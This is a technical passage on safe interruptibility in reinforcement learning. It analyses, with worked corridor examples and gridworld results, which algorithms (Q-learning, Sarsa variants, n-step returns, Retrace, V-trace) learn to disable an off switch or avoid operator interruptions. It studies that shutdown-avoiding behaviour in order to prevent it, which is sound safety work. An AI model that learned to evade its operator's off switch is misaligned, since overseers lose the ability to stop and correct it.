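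Recalculating the values after each change of policy would make the agent alternate between the two actions forever. A running agent could do worse, because while it chooses action 3 with certainty, it executes action 2 every time, so it never gets new data about action 3 and never corrects the estimate that made it choose that action. Langlois and Everitt note that ε-greedy exploration does not guarantee that an agent will try everything once something else can change its actions.

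The problem arises only when the override reacts to the policy. Sarsa does have a fixed point when the probability of interruption depends only on the state, as in the cases Orseau and Armstrong consider. A supervisor who steps in when the agent seems too likely to take a particular action is closer to the counterexample.

### The off switch against the whisky

Langlois and Everitt then ran all four types of algorithm on versions of the off-switch and whisky gridworlds. The desired answer in both columns of the table is No.

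| Algorithm | Usual label | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | on-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | on-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | on-policy | Yes | No |

Every algorithm that was right in one world was wrong in the other, because both worlds pose the same problem to the learner. An operator who holds the agent in place and a drink that makes it stumble both replace the actions it chose. A learner either accounts for both kinds of replacement or ignores both. The designers want it to ignore the operator and plan around the drink, but the data don't show which of the two replaced an action. The operator and the worn motor in the corridor are just as hard to tell apart, so an algorithm that ignores the operator will also enter the corridor with a worn motor.

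These agents used lookup tables, so the results test the theory under conditions close to those it assumes. Even so, the entry for Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch world is less reliable, because some runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the learning rate, which they fixed at 0.1 in that world because learning was very slow with shrinking rates. The results table records only whether the trained agent was more likely to move towards the button or the whisky at its first real choice.

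They made more important changes to the whisky world. They shrank the grid from six by three cells to four by two. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they made most of the drunken moves lead away from the goal. In the original, the whisky raises the agent's own exploration rate, but in their version something outside the agent mixes random moves into its choices.

This last change probably determines Virtual Sarsa's result. Virtual Sarsa draws its next action from the agent's own policy, so it doesn't account for random moves imposed from outside. If the whisky raised the agent's own exploration rate, the draws would include the extra random moves, and Virtual Sarsa should learn to avoid the flask while still leaving the off switch alone. The same update behaves this way in the corridor. So the trade-off between ignoring an off switch and accounting for self-damage is strict for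 changes outside the agent's program, such as a broken wheel, but looser for changes to probabilities that the program itself computes.

### Moving the whisky into the world

Langlois and Everitt propose that the designer decide, for each kind of interference, whether it belongs to the agent or to the environment. For the off switch, the learner should record the action the agent executed, so that the switch counts as an override. For the whisky, it should record the action the agent chose before the drink interfered. The stumbling then counts as part of the environment, like slippery ground, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both learn to plan around it.

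In the corridor, suppose an operator forces Stop with probability θ and a worn motor also turns 30% of the remaining Go commands into Stop. The designer records each command after the operator's possible override but before it reaches the motor. A recorded Go then earns 10 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so Q-learning assigns Go, and therefore Short, a value of 7. The agent takes Button because of the motor. If someone repairs the motor, the value returns to 10 and the agent takes Short. In either case, θ does not affect the result as long as it is below 1.

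This works only if the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state, as it does with a broken motor. It fails if a supervisor blocks the agent because of how its policy behaved in a simulation. The same choice in the same state could then have different consequences depending on the rest of the policy, which no rule about what follows an action in a state can express. The designer must also know about each kind of interference in advance and decide which kinds the agent should notice. Whether the agent notices an unexpected fault will depend on how the fault happens to be recorded.

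### How much the label still predicts

Langlois and Everitt conclude that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning "is not predictive", and that what matters is the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit. Leike and colleagues had evidence for their reading, but their whisky experiment could not have distinguished it from Langlois and Everitt's. The whisky changed the agent's own exploration rate, so the agent's own policy and the executed policy were the same, and Virtual and Empirical Sarsa would have behaved identically. Leike and colleagues did not treat the label as decisive either, since they acknowledged that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy algorithm safely interruptible.

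Part of the disagreement is about what "on-policy" means. If it means that the target policy is the same as the policy that generated the data, then Virtual Sarsa becomes off-policy as soon as someone overrides the agent, because the data come from the executed policy while the target is the agent's own policy. Under this strict definition, the label correctly predicts that Virtual Sarsa will ignore the override and Empirical Sarsa will not. Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa on-policy because it draws its next action from the current policy instead of taking a maximum. Programmers generally use the word this way too, and they label an algorithm long before anyone adds a way to override the agent. The strict label is accurate, but applying it requires first working out which actions go into the update, and those actions already show how the learner will react to an override.

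Part of their conclusion also holds however on-policy and off-policy are defined. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy in the strict sense, and both avoid interruptions, but in the corridor with the operator who reads the policy, one disables the switch and the other adjusts its policy to stay within the limit. For someone who relies on inspecting an agent before letting it act, this difference matters at least as much as whether the agent presses a button.

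The four objectives do not cover every algorithm either. Langlois and Everitt also tested a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. With the override in this test, the more probability the agent's policy gives an action, the less likely the agent is to execute it. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46 on average, since the agent mostly executed the other two. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm that directly raises the probability of actions followed by high rewards, divided its choices almost evenly between the two better actions. It earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignore overrides altogether.

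Langlois and Everitt give no reason for this and leave a precise account of REINFORCE to later work. A2C belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, so the four objectives alone do not explain why A2C learned to press the button.

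## What do multi-step returns let in?

The Rainbow agent that ignored the off switch in the gridworld tests did not use multi-step returns, which are a standard part of Rainbow. Q-learning moves an estimate towards one observed reward plus an estimate of all later rewards. The published version of Rainbow adds up three observed rewards and estimates the rest. Many deep reinforcement learning agents do something similar because it speeds up learning, but it also lets the operator's actions affect Q-learning's update target.

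### Several rewards before the estimate

An n-step return is an update target made of n observed rewards followed by one bootstrapped value. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, use it with Q-learning like this:

target = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(n−1) r_n + γ^n max_b Q(s_n, b).

The reward r₁ follows the action whose value the learner is updating, the other rewards follow the next n − 1 actions, and s_n is the state the agent reaches after all n. If the episode ends sooner, the target contains only the rewards up to the end. Setting n to 1 gives ordinary Q-learning.

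Suppose a corridor has six cells between Start and a reward of 10, and the learning rate is 1. On the first trip, one-step Q-learning changes only its estimate for the last move. Each later trip carries the reward's effect back by one more move, so the estimate at Start changes on the seventh trip. With n-step returns, it changes on the third trip if n = 3 and on the first if n = 7.

Longer returns also limit the build-up of errors. A one-step target includes any error in the next estimate, which already includes errors from the one after it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two actions each, where the wrong action sends the agent back to the beginning. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the performance of one-step DQN fell faster than that of a 64-step version, which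 relies on a chain with 1/64 as many estimates. The researchers arranged the data so that both versions had the same correct answer, and the comparison therefore shows the benefit of long returns without their main drawback.

That problem comes from r₂ and the rewards after it. Once the state and the executed action are fixed, θ doesn't affect r₁ or s₁. But r₂ depends on the action taken in s₁, which the operator may have chosen. The update therefore fails El Mhamdi and colleagues' neutrality test for every n above 1. The maximum at the end of the target doesn't fix this, because it replaces only the action after the last observed reward.

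In the original two-choice corridor, n = 2 is enough to remove the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. The target for Short becomes whatever the agent earns in Corridor. With θ = 0.5, that target averages 4.75, the same as Sarsa's value, so the agent takes Button. The agent's own random moves enter the target in the same way.

### Taking turns between two policies

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that it was unclear which policy's values n-step Q-learning estimates when n is above 1. Rowland, Dabney and Munos (2020), in *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning*, gave an answer for a fixed target policy π.

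They write T^π for the operator that performs an average one-step update when the next action comes from π, and T^μ for the same operator when it comes from the behaviour policy μ. The n-step update without correction is, on average,

(T^μ)^(n−1) T^π.

The proof is by induction on n. When n = 1, the target contains a reward and an average over π, which corresponds to applying T^π. Each additional observed reward adds an action taken by μ before that average, and averaging over this action applies T^μ once more.

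The fixed point is the value of a policy that alternates between one step of π and n − 1 steps of μ. The action whose value the learner is updating takes the place of π's first step. No agent behaves this way, so the estimates describe neither μ, the policy the agent follows, nor π, the policy it is learning about.

When an operator overrides the agent, μ is the policy actually executed, including the overrides. In Q-learning, π is the greedy policy, which changes as the estimates change, so the result does not fully cover that case. The result applies directly in the corridor, because Go is the greedy action in every cell once the agent has discovered the reward.

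### Six cells

Suppose an operator forces Stop with probability 0.1 in each cell of the same six-cell corridor, ending the episode with no reward. The agent does not explore at random, rewards are not discounted, and the alternative at Start is still Button, worth 8. An agent that enters the corridor gets through all six cells with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

With n = 2, the target for entering uses the action executed in cell 1 and then the highest estimate in cell 2. That estimate in turn uses the action executed in cell 3 and the highest estimate in cell 4, and so on. Only interruptions in cells 1, 3 and 5 therefore lower the value at the entrance, which becomes 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The table gives the values for other return lengths, with the interruption rate above which the agent would prefer Button.

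| n | Cells whose interruptions count | Value of entering | Choice at Start | Button preferred when θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | Corridor | never |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 7.29 | Button | 7.2% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6.56 | Button | 5.4% |
| 4 to 6 | all but one | 5.90 | Button | 4.4% |
| 7 or more | all | 5.31 | Button | 3.7% |

Adding the first extra reward, by going from n = 1 to n = 2, lowers the value by 2.71. All further increases in n combined lower it by only another 1.98. From n = 7 onward, the target contains no estimate, and the learner gives the corridor the same value as Sarsa would.

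The two-step learner's choice can depend on where the operator interrupts, even when the risk is the same. Suppose the operator interrupts in only one cell, half the time. If that is cell 1, the learner values the corridor at 5 and takes Button. If it is cell 2, the learner values the corridor at 10 and goes in. Once in cell 1, it values the next move at only 5. A neural network would probably blur this pattern, since neighbouring cells share parameters. Still, an engineer who tests an off switch in one cell could get a different result in the next.

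### The whisky at n = 3

Leike and colleagues knew about this effect, so they limited Rainbow to n = 1. They mention, for example, that with n = 3 the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. They call Rainbow off-policy only when it does not use multi-step returns.

This remark appears in the description of the set-up, and no learning curve was published for it, so readers cannot tell how many runs with n = 3 avoided the flask or how long they took.

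The remark is plausible, though, as a rough calculation shows. After drinking, the agent picks a random move 90% of the time. With four directions, it makes the move it wants 32.5% of the time and each of the others 22.5% of the time, so on average it gets 0.1 cells closer to the goal per move. One-step Q-learning assumes a full cell per move. A three-step learner assumes two drunken moves for every sober one, or 1.2 cells per three moves. If the goal is four cells from the flask, it expects to need about 10 moves instead of 4. The six extra moves cost 6 points, and the whisky is worth 5. (The calculation leaves out walls and sideways detours.)

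The off-switch environment in the same test suite may give a different result. An interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, and the agent loses one point per step. A three-step target that begins before the interruption contains at most two of the held steps. After that it uses the best estimate for the interruption cell, which comes from episodes in which the agent could keep moving. In the target, being held therefore amounts to a delay of at most two steps. With the discount these agents used, the agent loses about 3 points from such a delay, which happens half the time, and 4 points every time it takes the detour over the button. By this estimate, Rainbow with n = 3 would avoid the whisky and leave the button alone, but Leike and colleagues report no such run.

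In the six-cell corridor, an interruption ends the episode, so no later estimate can mask the loss. How much a multi-step learner reacts to interruptions therefore depends on how soon they cause a loss, as well as on n and θ.

### Mixing the lengths

A designer can also average over returns of different lengths instead of choosing one n. Peng's Q(λ), a method from the 1990s, gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(n−1). With λ = 0.5, the one-step return has a weight of 1/2 and the two-step return has a weight of 1/4. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting λ = 1 uses only observed rewards.

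Kozuno, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning*, proved where it settles when the behaviour policy does not change. The fixed point is the value of the best policy of the form

λ × behaviour policy + (1 − λ) × any policy.

At each step, this mixed policy follows the behaviour policy with probability λ. In the corridor, the agent then stops at each cell with probability 0.1λ, so entering is worth 10 × (1 − 0.1λ)⁶. This is 8.33 for λ = 0.3, 7.35 for λ = 0.5 and 5.31 for λ = 1. The agent switches to Button when λ exceeds about 0.37. All six cells affect the value of entering equally, so the two-step learner's odd pattern disappears.

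Sutton and Barto conjectured in an early edition of their textbook that the method would converge to a hybrid of the behaviour policy's values and the optimal ones, but Kozuno and colleagues' theorem shows that it need not. In the corridor, for example, a simple average of the two would be 7.66, not 7.35.

Kozuno and colleagues' second theorem looks more encouraging for anyone who wants the learner to ignore interruptions. It covers a behaviour policy that changes during training, with a share α of the current greedy policy mixed in after each update. If α is at least 1 − λ, Peng's Q(λ) converges to the optimal policy, because the bias fades as the behaviour policy comes to match the target policy. They suggest that this condition often holds for agents that train from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and that it helps explain why uncorrected methods work so well.

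But the theorem applies only if the mismatch between the executed policy and the greedy one goes away. In ordinary training it can, because the agent's outdated habits disappear as it learns and its designers can reduce its exploration. An operator who forces Stop in 10% of cases maintains the mismatch for as long as the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme increases it, because it requires θ to rise towards 1 during training. So a multi-step learner can converge to the optimal policy in ordinary training and still learn to avoid the off switch when it is interrupted.

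### Why practitioners accept the bias

Designers could remove the bias by weighting each return according to how likely the target policy was to take the same actions. Many leave it in, because agents trained with uncorrected returns have scored well.

Hessel and colleagues built Rainbow by adding six improvements to DQN. To find out which mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained the agent on 57 Atari games. The two most important were multi-step returns and prioritised replay, which replays surprising experience more often. Removing either caused a large drop in the median score, and the full agent did better than either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. Removing multi-step returns slowed early learning, as expected, but also lowered the final score. Of n = 1, 3 and 5, both 3 and 5 did well at first, and 3 was best by the end.

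That evidence came from one large agent, with few runs per game. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton used a much smaller task so that they could run every variant 100 times. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses one point per time step. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units for 500 episodes, using a replay buffer of 20,000 steps and an exploration rate of 0.1. The table shows the average score per episode for Q-learning without correction.

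| n | First 50 episodes | Last 50 episodes | All 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,155 | −441 | −351 |
| 3 | −759 | −132 | −241 |
| 5 | −609 | −126 | −199 |
| 10 | −404 | −125 | −161 |
| 20 | −305 | −128 | −154 |

Longer returns helped mainly at the start of training. By the end, every n from 3 upwards gave nearly the same result, while n = 1 did worse and varied widely between runs.

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton also compared one-step Sarsa with and without off-policy correction. Sarsa's update uses the next action stored in the replay buffer, which the agent's current policy might not have chosen. Over all of training, the average return was −829 with correction and −309 without it. Correction helped only during the first 50 episodes. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton call this finding specific to the problem and suggest that a designer might correct early in training and stop later.

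Rowland and colleagues explain such results as a trade-off among three quantities: how noisy the updates are, how fast they approach their fixed point, and how far that fixed point is from the right answer. They prove that no update using limited data can do well on all three in every environment. Uncorrected returns give up accuracy for speed and low noise. With a discount of 0.997, a one-step update is guaranteed to remove only 0.3% of the largest error, while a ten-step update removes about 3%. In a test on a chain of 20 states, long uncorrected returns were among the most accurate methods when data were scarce, but their bias started to become the main source of error as data accumulated. A short training run can therefore make a long return look better than it would after more training.

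No operator overrode the agent in any of these experiments. Its behaviour differed from the target policy only because it explored and reused its own older experience, so the bias was probably small. The experiments are good evidence that uncorrected returns work well in ordinary training, but they don't show that the same bias is harmless when an operator overrides the agent.

Choosing n by score would make the problem worse. In the six-cell corridor with interruptions, the one-step learner goes in and earns 5.31 on average, while every learner with n of 2 or more takes Button and earns 8. An engineer who tried several values of n and kept the highest-scoring one would reject n = 1, the only value whose learner leaves the switch alone.

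### From longer returns to chunks of actions

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, note that large-scale systems often use uncorrected returns because they are simple to implement. Interest in them has also grown in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Park and colleagues trained several offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. Standard methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks, even with networks of up to 591 million parameters. N-step returns substantially improved how performance scaled with data, and in some cases also raised final performance.

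Li, Zhou and Levine got a less favourable result on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks, where agents trained first on recorded data and then on their own experience. For all three base methods, the uncorrected n-step version ended with a lower average success rate than the one-step version: 57% against 58%, 50% against 63%, and 44% against 47%. The recordings came from behaviour not aimed at the agent's task, which probably made the bias larger than in Atari. Park and colleagues also used this kind of data, but their tasks were longer, so there was more to gain from fewer bootstrapping steps.

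Li, Zhou and Levine's remedy is to estimate the value of a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk. Their network takes the state and the next five actions together. The five observed rewards then come from the same actions whose value the learner is updating, so they no longer bias the estimate towards the behaviour policy. The best chunked versions reached 86% on the same tasks. Other recent robot-learning methods also use chunks, including *SEAR* (2026), which still describes the difference between replayed and current behaviour as a fundamental problem of n-step returns in off-policy learning. *Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks* (2025) uses returns that can be shorter than the chunk. It identifies a new difficulty when they are shorter, because the observed rewards then contain no information about the chunk's last actions.

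Chunks can make Q-learning's values independent of interruptions again, provided the learner records the executed actions. In the six-cell corridor, an interrupted run then counts as evidence about a chunk that contains Stop. A chunk made only of Go moves keeps its full value at any θ below 1, and the agent enters the corridor. Learning is slower, however, because an attempt interrupted at any step provides no example of the all-Go chunk. At θ = 0.1, about 59% of attempts at five Go moves in a row succeed. At θ = 0.5, only about 3% do, whereas a one-step learner would still record Go on half of its visits.

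*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that chunk values are free of this bias under one more condition, that the recorded actions do not depend on the states the agent passes through during the chunk. An operator who interrupts at random meets this condition, but one who reacts to danger does not. Suppose a forklift blocks the second cell of a two-cell corridor in half the runs, so that going on would earn 0 instead of 10, and the operator forces Stop whenever the forklift is there. The data then contain two Go moves in a row only from runs without a forklift. The learner therefore values this chunk at 10, but an agent that committed to both moves in advance, with no operator to stop it, would earn 5 on average.

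## Do importance-sampling corrections shut it out again?

Multi-step returns let an operator influence Q-learning because the later rewards depend on actions that the operator may have chosen. Several methods keep the longer returns but correct for this. In the corridor example, some restore the value of Short to 10 at any interruption rate below 1, while others restore it only partly. The differences come mainly from whether the method learns values for actions or only for states, and from whose action probabilities the program stores.

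### Counting some runs more than others

The simplest correction, importance sampling, gives more weight to returns whose actions the target policy would have been likely to take. The weight for one action is its importance ratio,

ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

which is the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. For a longer return, the learner multiplies the ratios of all the actions after the first. The first action needs no ratio, because the learner wants to know what follows that action however it came about.

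Suppose θ = 0.5 in the two-choice corridor and the target policy is greedy, so it always chooses Go. The agent executes Go with probability 0.475, so the importance-sampling ratio is 1/0.475, or about 2.1, for Go and 0 for Stop. The two-step target for Short is then about 21 after Go and 0 after Stop. Its average is 0.475 × 21.05 = 10, and the agent takes Short.

The average is right at every θ below 1, but the individual targets vary widely. Their standard deviation is 10.5 at θ = 0.5 and 102 at θ = 0.99. At θ = 0.99, about one run in 105 gives a target of 1,053 and the rest give 0. Reducing the standard error of the average to 1 point takes about 110 runs at θ = 0.5 and more than 10,000 at θ = 0.99.

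Longer returns make this worse because the ratios multiply. If the operator forces Stop half the time in every cell of the six-cell corridor, and the agent never explores, one attempt in 64 gives a target of 640 and the rest give 0. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016) show in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* that, in endless tasks where the ratios at different steps are independent, the variance of the whole sum can stay finite only if the variance of a single ratio is below 1/γ². In a long task where every state resembled Corridor, with γ = 0.99, the variance of a single ratio would exceed this limit once θ passed about 0.48.

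### The probabilities in the log

These results assume that the program divides by the probabilities of the executed policy. In practice, the program is more likely to have stored the probabilities from the agent's own policy. For example, Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's replay buffer stored the probability that the agent's policy gave each action at the time.

When the log records the agent's own probabilities, the correction removes the effect of the agent's random moves but leaves the operator's effect in full. The ratio for Go is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the target for Short is 10.5 on the 47.5% of runs where Go happens. That averages 5 over all runs, and the agent takes Button. At an interruption rate of θ, Short is worth 10 × (1 − θ), so the agent switches to Button once θ passes 0.2.

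The program can instead estimate the executed probabilities from the data, and these estimates can work even better than the true probabilities, as Munos and colleagues remark. For example, suppose the agent visits Corridor 100 times and executes Go 41 times, fewer than expected. Dividing by the true probability gives an average target of 8.6, whereas dividing by the observed frequency of 0.41 gives exactly 10. A network that rarely receives the same state twice can't rely on such counts, so it would have to learn a model of the operator.

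The right probabilities are easier to get when the change to the agent's actions happens inside the program. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), a method for training several agents together, perturbs the agents' action probabilities so that the agents explore. It then divides by the perturbed probabilities, which produced the data.

Even with the right probabilities, the correction fails if the operator reacts to something missing from the state. In the forklift example, giving more weight to the runs without a forklift would not make them a fair sample.

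### Subtracting the value of the action that happened

Munos and colleagues put most of the known corrections into one formula, which starts from the current estimate and adds a series of errors:

target = Q(s₀, a₀) + δ₀ + γ c₁ δ₁ + γ² c₁ c₂ δ₂ + …

Each δ is a temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its one-step update target:

δ_t = r_(t+1) + γ Σ_b π(b | s_(t+1)) Q(s_(t+1), b) − Q(s_t, a_t).

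The weights c, called traces, determine how much the later errors count. Setting them all to 0 leaves the one-step target of Expected Sarsa, or of Q-learning if π is greedy. The corrections differ in how they set the traces. The designer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1.

| Correction | Trace for an executed action | Uses μ? | Do average updates converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | Yes | For any μ |
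| Q(λ) with off-policy corrections | λ | No | If μ is close enough to π |
| Tree backup | λπ | No | For any μ |
| Retrace | λ × the smaller of 1 and π/μ | Yes | For any μ |

All four have the same fixed point, the values of π. To see why, suppose the estimates in Corridor are already right, at 10 for Go and 0 for Stop. If the agent executes Go, the error δ₁ is 10 − 10 = 0. If the operator forces Stop, δ₁ is 0 − 0 = 0. Multiplying zero by any trace gives zero, so the target for Short is 10 after either action. In environments with random outcomes, individual errors are not zero, but they average to zero for each state and executed action. Wrong traces therefore can't move the fixed point.

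Retrace thus values Short at 10 with a greedy target and at 9.5 with the exploring policy as its target, whether the program stores the executed policy's probabilities or the agent's own. Importance sampling in this form is also safe when the logged probabilities are wrong. The plain version went wrong because it multiplies the rewards themselves, which do not average zero.

An uncorrected return fits almost the same formula, with every trace at 1, but its later errors subtract the target policy's average value for the state instead of the value of the executed action. After a forced Stop, the error is therefore 0 − 10 = −10, which the learner counts against Short.

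Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections*, describe their method as a correction to the rewards instead of the probabilities. The learner adds to each later reward the target policy's average value in that state minus the value of the executed action. A forced Stop earns 0, and the learner adds 10 − 0 to make up for the interruption. The method needs a good estimate of the two actions' values, but not the operator's action probabilities.

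The operator does affect the updates until the estimates are right. Suppose the estimate for Go has only reached 4. With λ = 1 and a greedy target, this method and Retrace both give Short a target of 10 after Go and 4 after Stop. The average target is 9.7 without an operator and 6.85 at θ = 0.5. Interruptions therefore make the estimate for Short rise more slowly, and the agent may prefer Button for a while. Both methods fail El Mhamdi and colleagues' neutrality test because the action executed in Corridor affects the update for Short, but the values they converge to do not depend on θ.

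Neural networks weaken the argument because they may never fit all the values exactly. If a network always values Go at 9 because it doesn't fully distinguish Corridor from some other state, the error after Go stays at 1. Retrace's target for Short then averages 9.95 without an operator and about 9.5 at θ = 0.5. The operator's effect on the target is small here, but it grows with the network's errors.

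### What wrong probabilities can still break

A fixed point is useful only if the estimates converge to it. Munos and colleagues prove that each round of average updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as long as every trace lies between 0 and the true ratio π/μ. Retrace meets this condition by capping each ratio at 1, but it needs μ to compute the ratio.

Suppose a robot's policy chooses to switch between two rooms 95% of the time, but an operator holds it in its current room 80% of the time. The learner is estimating the value of the robot's own policy, and the log records that policy's probabilities, which ignore the operator. Every ratio is then 1, so Retrace never reduces a trace. In a calculation for this example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, replacing every estimate with its average target would roughly triple the remaining error in each round and reverse its sign. With the true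 probabilities, the trace for staying put would be 0.05/0.81, or about 0.06, and the error would shrink by at least 10% per round.

A moderate learning rate would make this robot's error shrink after all. The error changes sign each time, so moving the estimates less than about half of the way towards their targets reduces it. But this is a property of the example, and the theorem gives no guarantee without the condition on the traces.

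If the learner's target is the agent's own policy and the log contains that policy's probabilities, Retrace becomes the same algorithm as Q(λ) with off-policy corrections. Harutyunyan and colleagues' guarantee then applies:

λ × d < (1 − γ)/γ.

Here d measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in the state where that sum is largest, so it lies between 0 and 2. For the two-room robot, d is 1.52, so the guarantee holds only for λ below about 0.07. When the target is the greedy policy, the proof requires λ < (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. With λ that small, the method is almost the same as one-step Q-learning.

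Tree backup avoids the problem because its traces do not involve μ. Since no probability exceeds 1, π is never larger than π/μ, and the condition always holds. However, tree backup discards information even when the data come from the agent's own policy. If that policy picks evenly among four actions, the trace shrinks to 1/4 after one step and 1/64 after three, whereas Retrace would keep it at 1. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) also identifies on-policy data as the case where tree backup cuts traces most excessively.

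Not every way of limiting the ratios is safe. *Truncated importance sampling* is similar to Retrace, but it multiplies all the ratios first and limits only the product to 1. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this method can diverge in at least one problem. If a ratio of 10 comes before a ratio of 0.1, the limited product is 1 after each step. The effective trace for the second step is therefore 1, ten times the true ratio, which breaks the condition.

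The proof that Retrace finds the optimal values from individual samples, not just on average, has additional conditions that interruptions can affect. The agent must keep visiting every state and action at some minimum rate. A constant θ below 1 allows this, but Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, in which θ approaches 1, can drive the rate of uninterrupted actions to zero. The proof also requires a technical condition, which Munos and colleagues show holds when the greedy action is equally likely in every state. Their example doesn't cover an operator who interrupts in Corridor but not at Start, because the greedy action is then more likely in one state than the other.

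### Stopping at the first departure

Watkins, who introduced Q-learning, also proposed a multi-step version that uses later errors only while the actions remain greedy. Its trace is λ for a greedy action and 0 for any other. Retrace does the same when the target policy is greedy, because the ratio is then at least 1 for the greedy action and 0 for every other. Munos and colleagues used this connection to give what they believe is the first proof that Watkins's method converges, 27 years after its publication.

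The cut is practical when an operator overrides the agent, because the learner needs a record of which action was taken but not its probability. After a forced Stop in Corridor, the learner ignores what follows and uses its best estimate for Corridor, which is 10.

Frequent interruptions do shorten the useful stretches of experience. With ε = 0.1 and no operator, an agent makes its first non-greedy move after about 20 steps on average. If an operator forces a non-greedy action half the time, the average falls to about 2 steps, and the method loses most of its advantage over one-step Q-learning.

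*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed et al., 2024) brings the method back to deep reinforcement learning. Its agents learn from each step as it arrives and then discard it, whereas most deep learning agents train on stored batches. One of them, Stream-Q, keeps a running record of which network parameters contributed to recent estimates and uses each new error to adjust all of those parameters. It erases the record whenever the next action is not greedy.

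Stream-Q learned to play Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory. Over a 500,000-step run, its win rate rose from about 45% in the first 50,000 steps to about 97% in the last 50,000. By contrast, a stripped-down DQN that kept only one step of experience scored close to random play across 58 Atari games. The cut is therefore compatible with effective deep learning, although Stream-Q's results also depend on several other techniques that keep training stable.

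The published pseudocode tests the action that the agent has just chosen. This is enough when the agent always carries out its choice, but if an operator might replace that choice, the program has to test the executed action instead. If a programmer recorded the executed actions correctly but forgot to change this test, the learner would not cut after a forced Stop. Its fixed point would still be 10, because the error after Stop averages zero, but the algorithm would now be Q(λ) with off-policy corrections, which has a guarantee only for very small λ.

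### V-trace and the missing action values

The argument for Retrace requires a separate value estimate for each action, which many agents do not have. Actor-critic algorithms, which use a value estimate to train a policy, usually learn only one value, V(s), for each state. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a correction called V-trace for such agents. In the paper's system, many copies of the agent collect experience and send it to a central learner, whose policy may be several updates ahead of theirs when the data arrive.

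V-trace uses two limited ratios. Its later errors have the form

ρ_t × [ r_(t+1) + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) ],

where ρ_t is the importance ratio, cut off at a level written ρ̄. The traces that carry these errors back to earlier states are ratios with their own limit, c̄. Espeholt and colleagues prove that c̄ affects only the speed of learning, while ρ̄ affects the fixed point.

After a forced Stop in Corridor, the bracket is 0 − V(Corridor), which isn't zero unless V itself is zero. The errors for Go and Stop have to balance each other, so their relative weights determine the answer. V-trace settles on the value of a policy that lies between the target and the behaviour policy. Its probability for each action is proportional to

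the smaller of ρ̄ μ(a | s) and π(a | s).

Suppose the target is the agent's exploring policy, which chooses Go 95% of the time, and ρ̄ is 1. At θ = 0.5, the smaller numbers are 0.475 for Go and 0.05 for Stop. Dividing by their sum gives Go a probability of about 0.905, so Short is worth 9.05. It would be worth 9.5 with the full correction and 4.75 with none. At θ = 0.99, the number for Go falls to 0.0095 and Short is worth 1.6. The agent switches to Button when θ passes about 0.79.

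| Limit ρ̄ and log | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, executed probabilities | 9.45 | 9.05 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| 10, executed probabilities | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 6.55 |
| 100, executed probabilities | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 or more, own probabilities | 8.55 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The middle rows follow from a bound on the importance-sampling ratio. An operator who interrupts with probability θ leaves the agent's own policy in charge the rest of the time, so each action's probability is at least 1 − θ times its probability under that policy. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − θ) if the target is the agent's own policy and the data are fresh. A limit of 10 on the ratio removes the operator's effect up to θ = 0.9, and a limit of 100 removes it up to 0.99, but higher limits make the updates noisier.

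Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best. In their experiments, the only mismatch between the two policies came from delays and, in some runs, replayed data. A low limit does little harm when the policies are close, but it offers the least protection against a reliable off switch.

The bottom row is probably the more serious problem. In IMPALA, each copy of the agent sends the learner the action probabilities that its own policy computed. If an operator overrode those actions without changing the log, and the policy had not changed since, every ratio would be 1. V-trace would then make no correction, and Short would be worth 4.75 at θ = 0.5, as it is for Sarsa.

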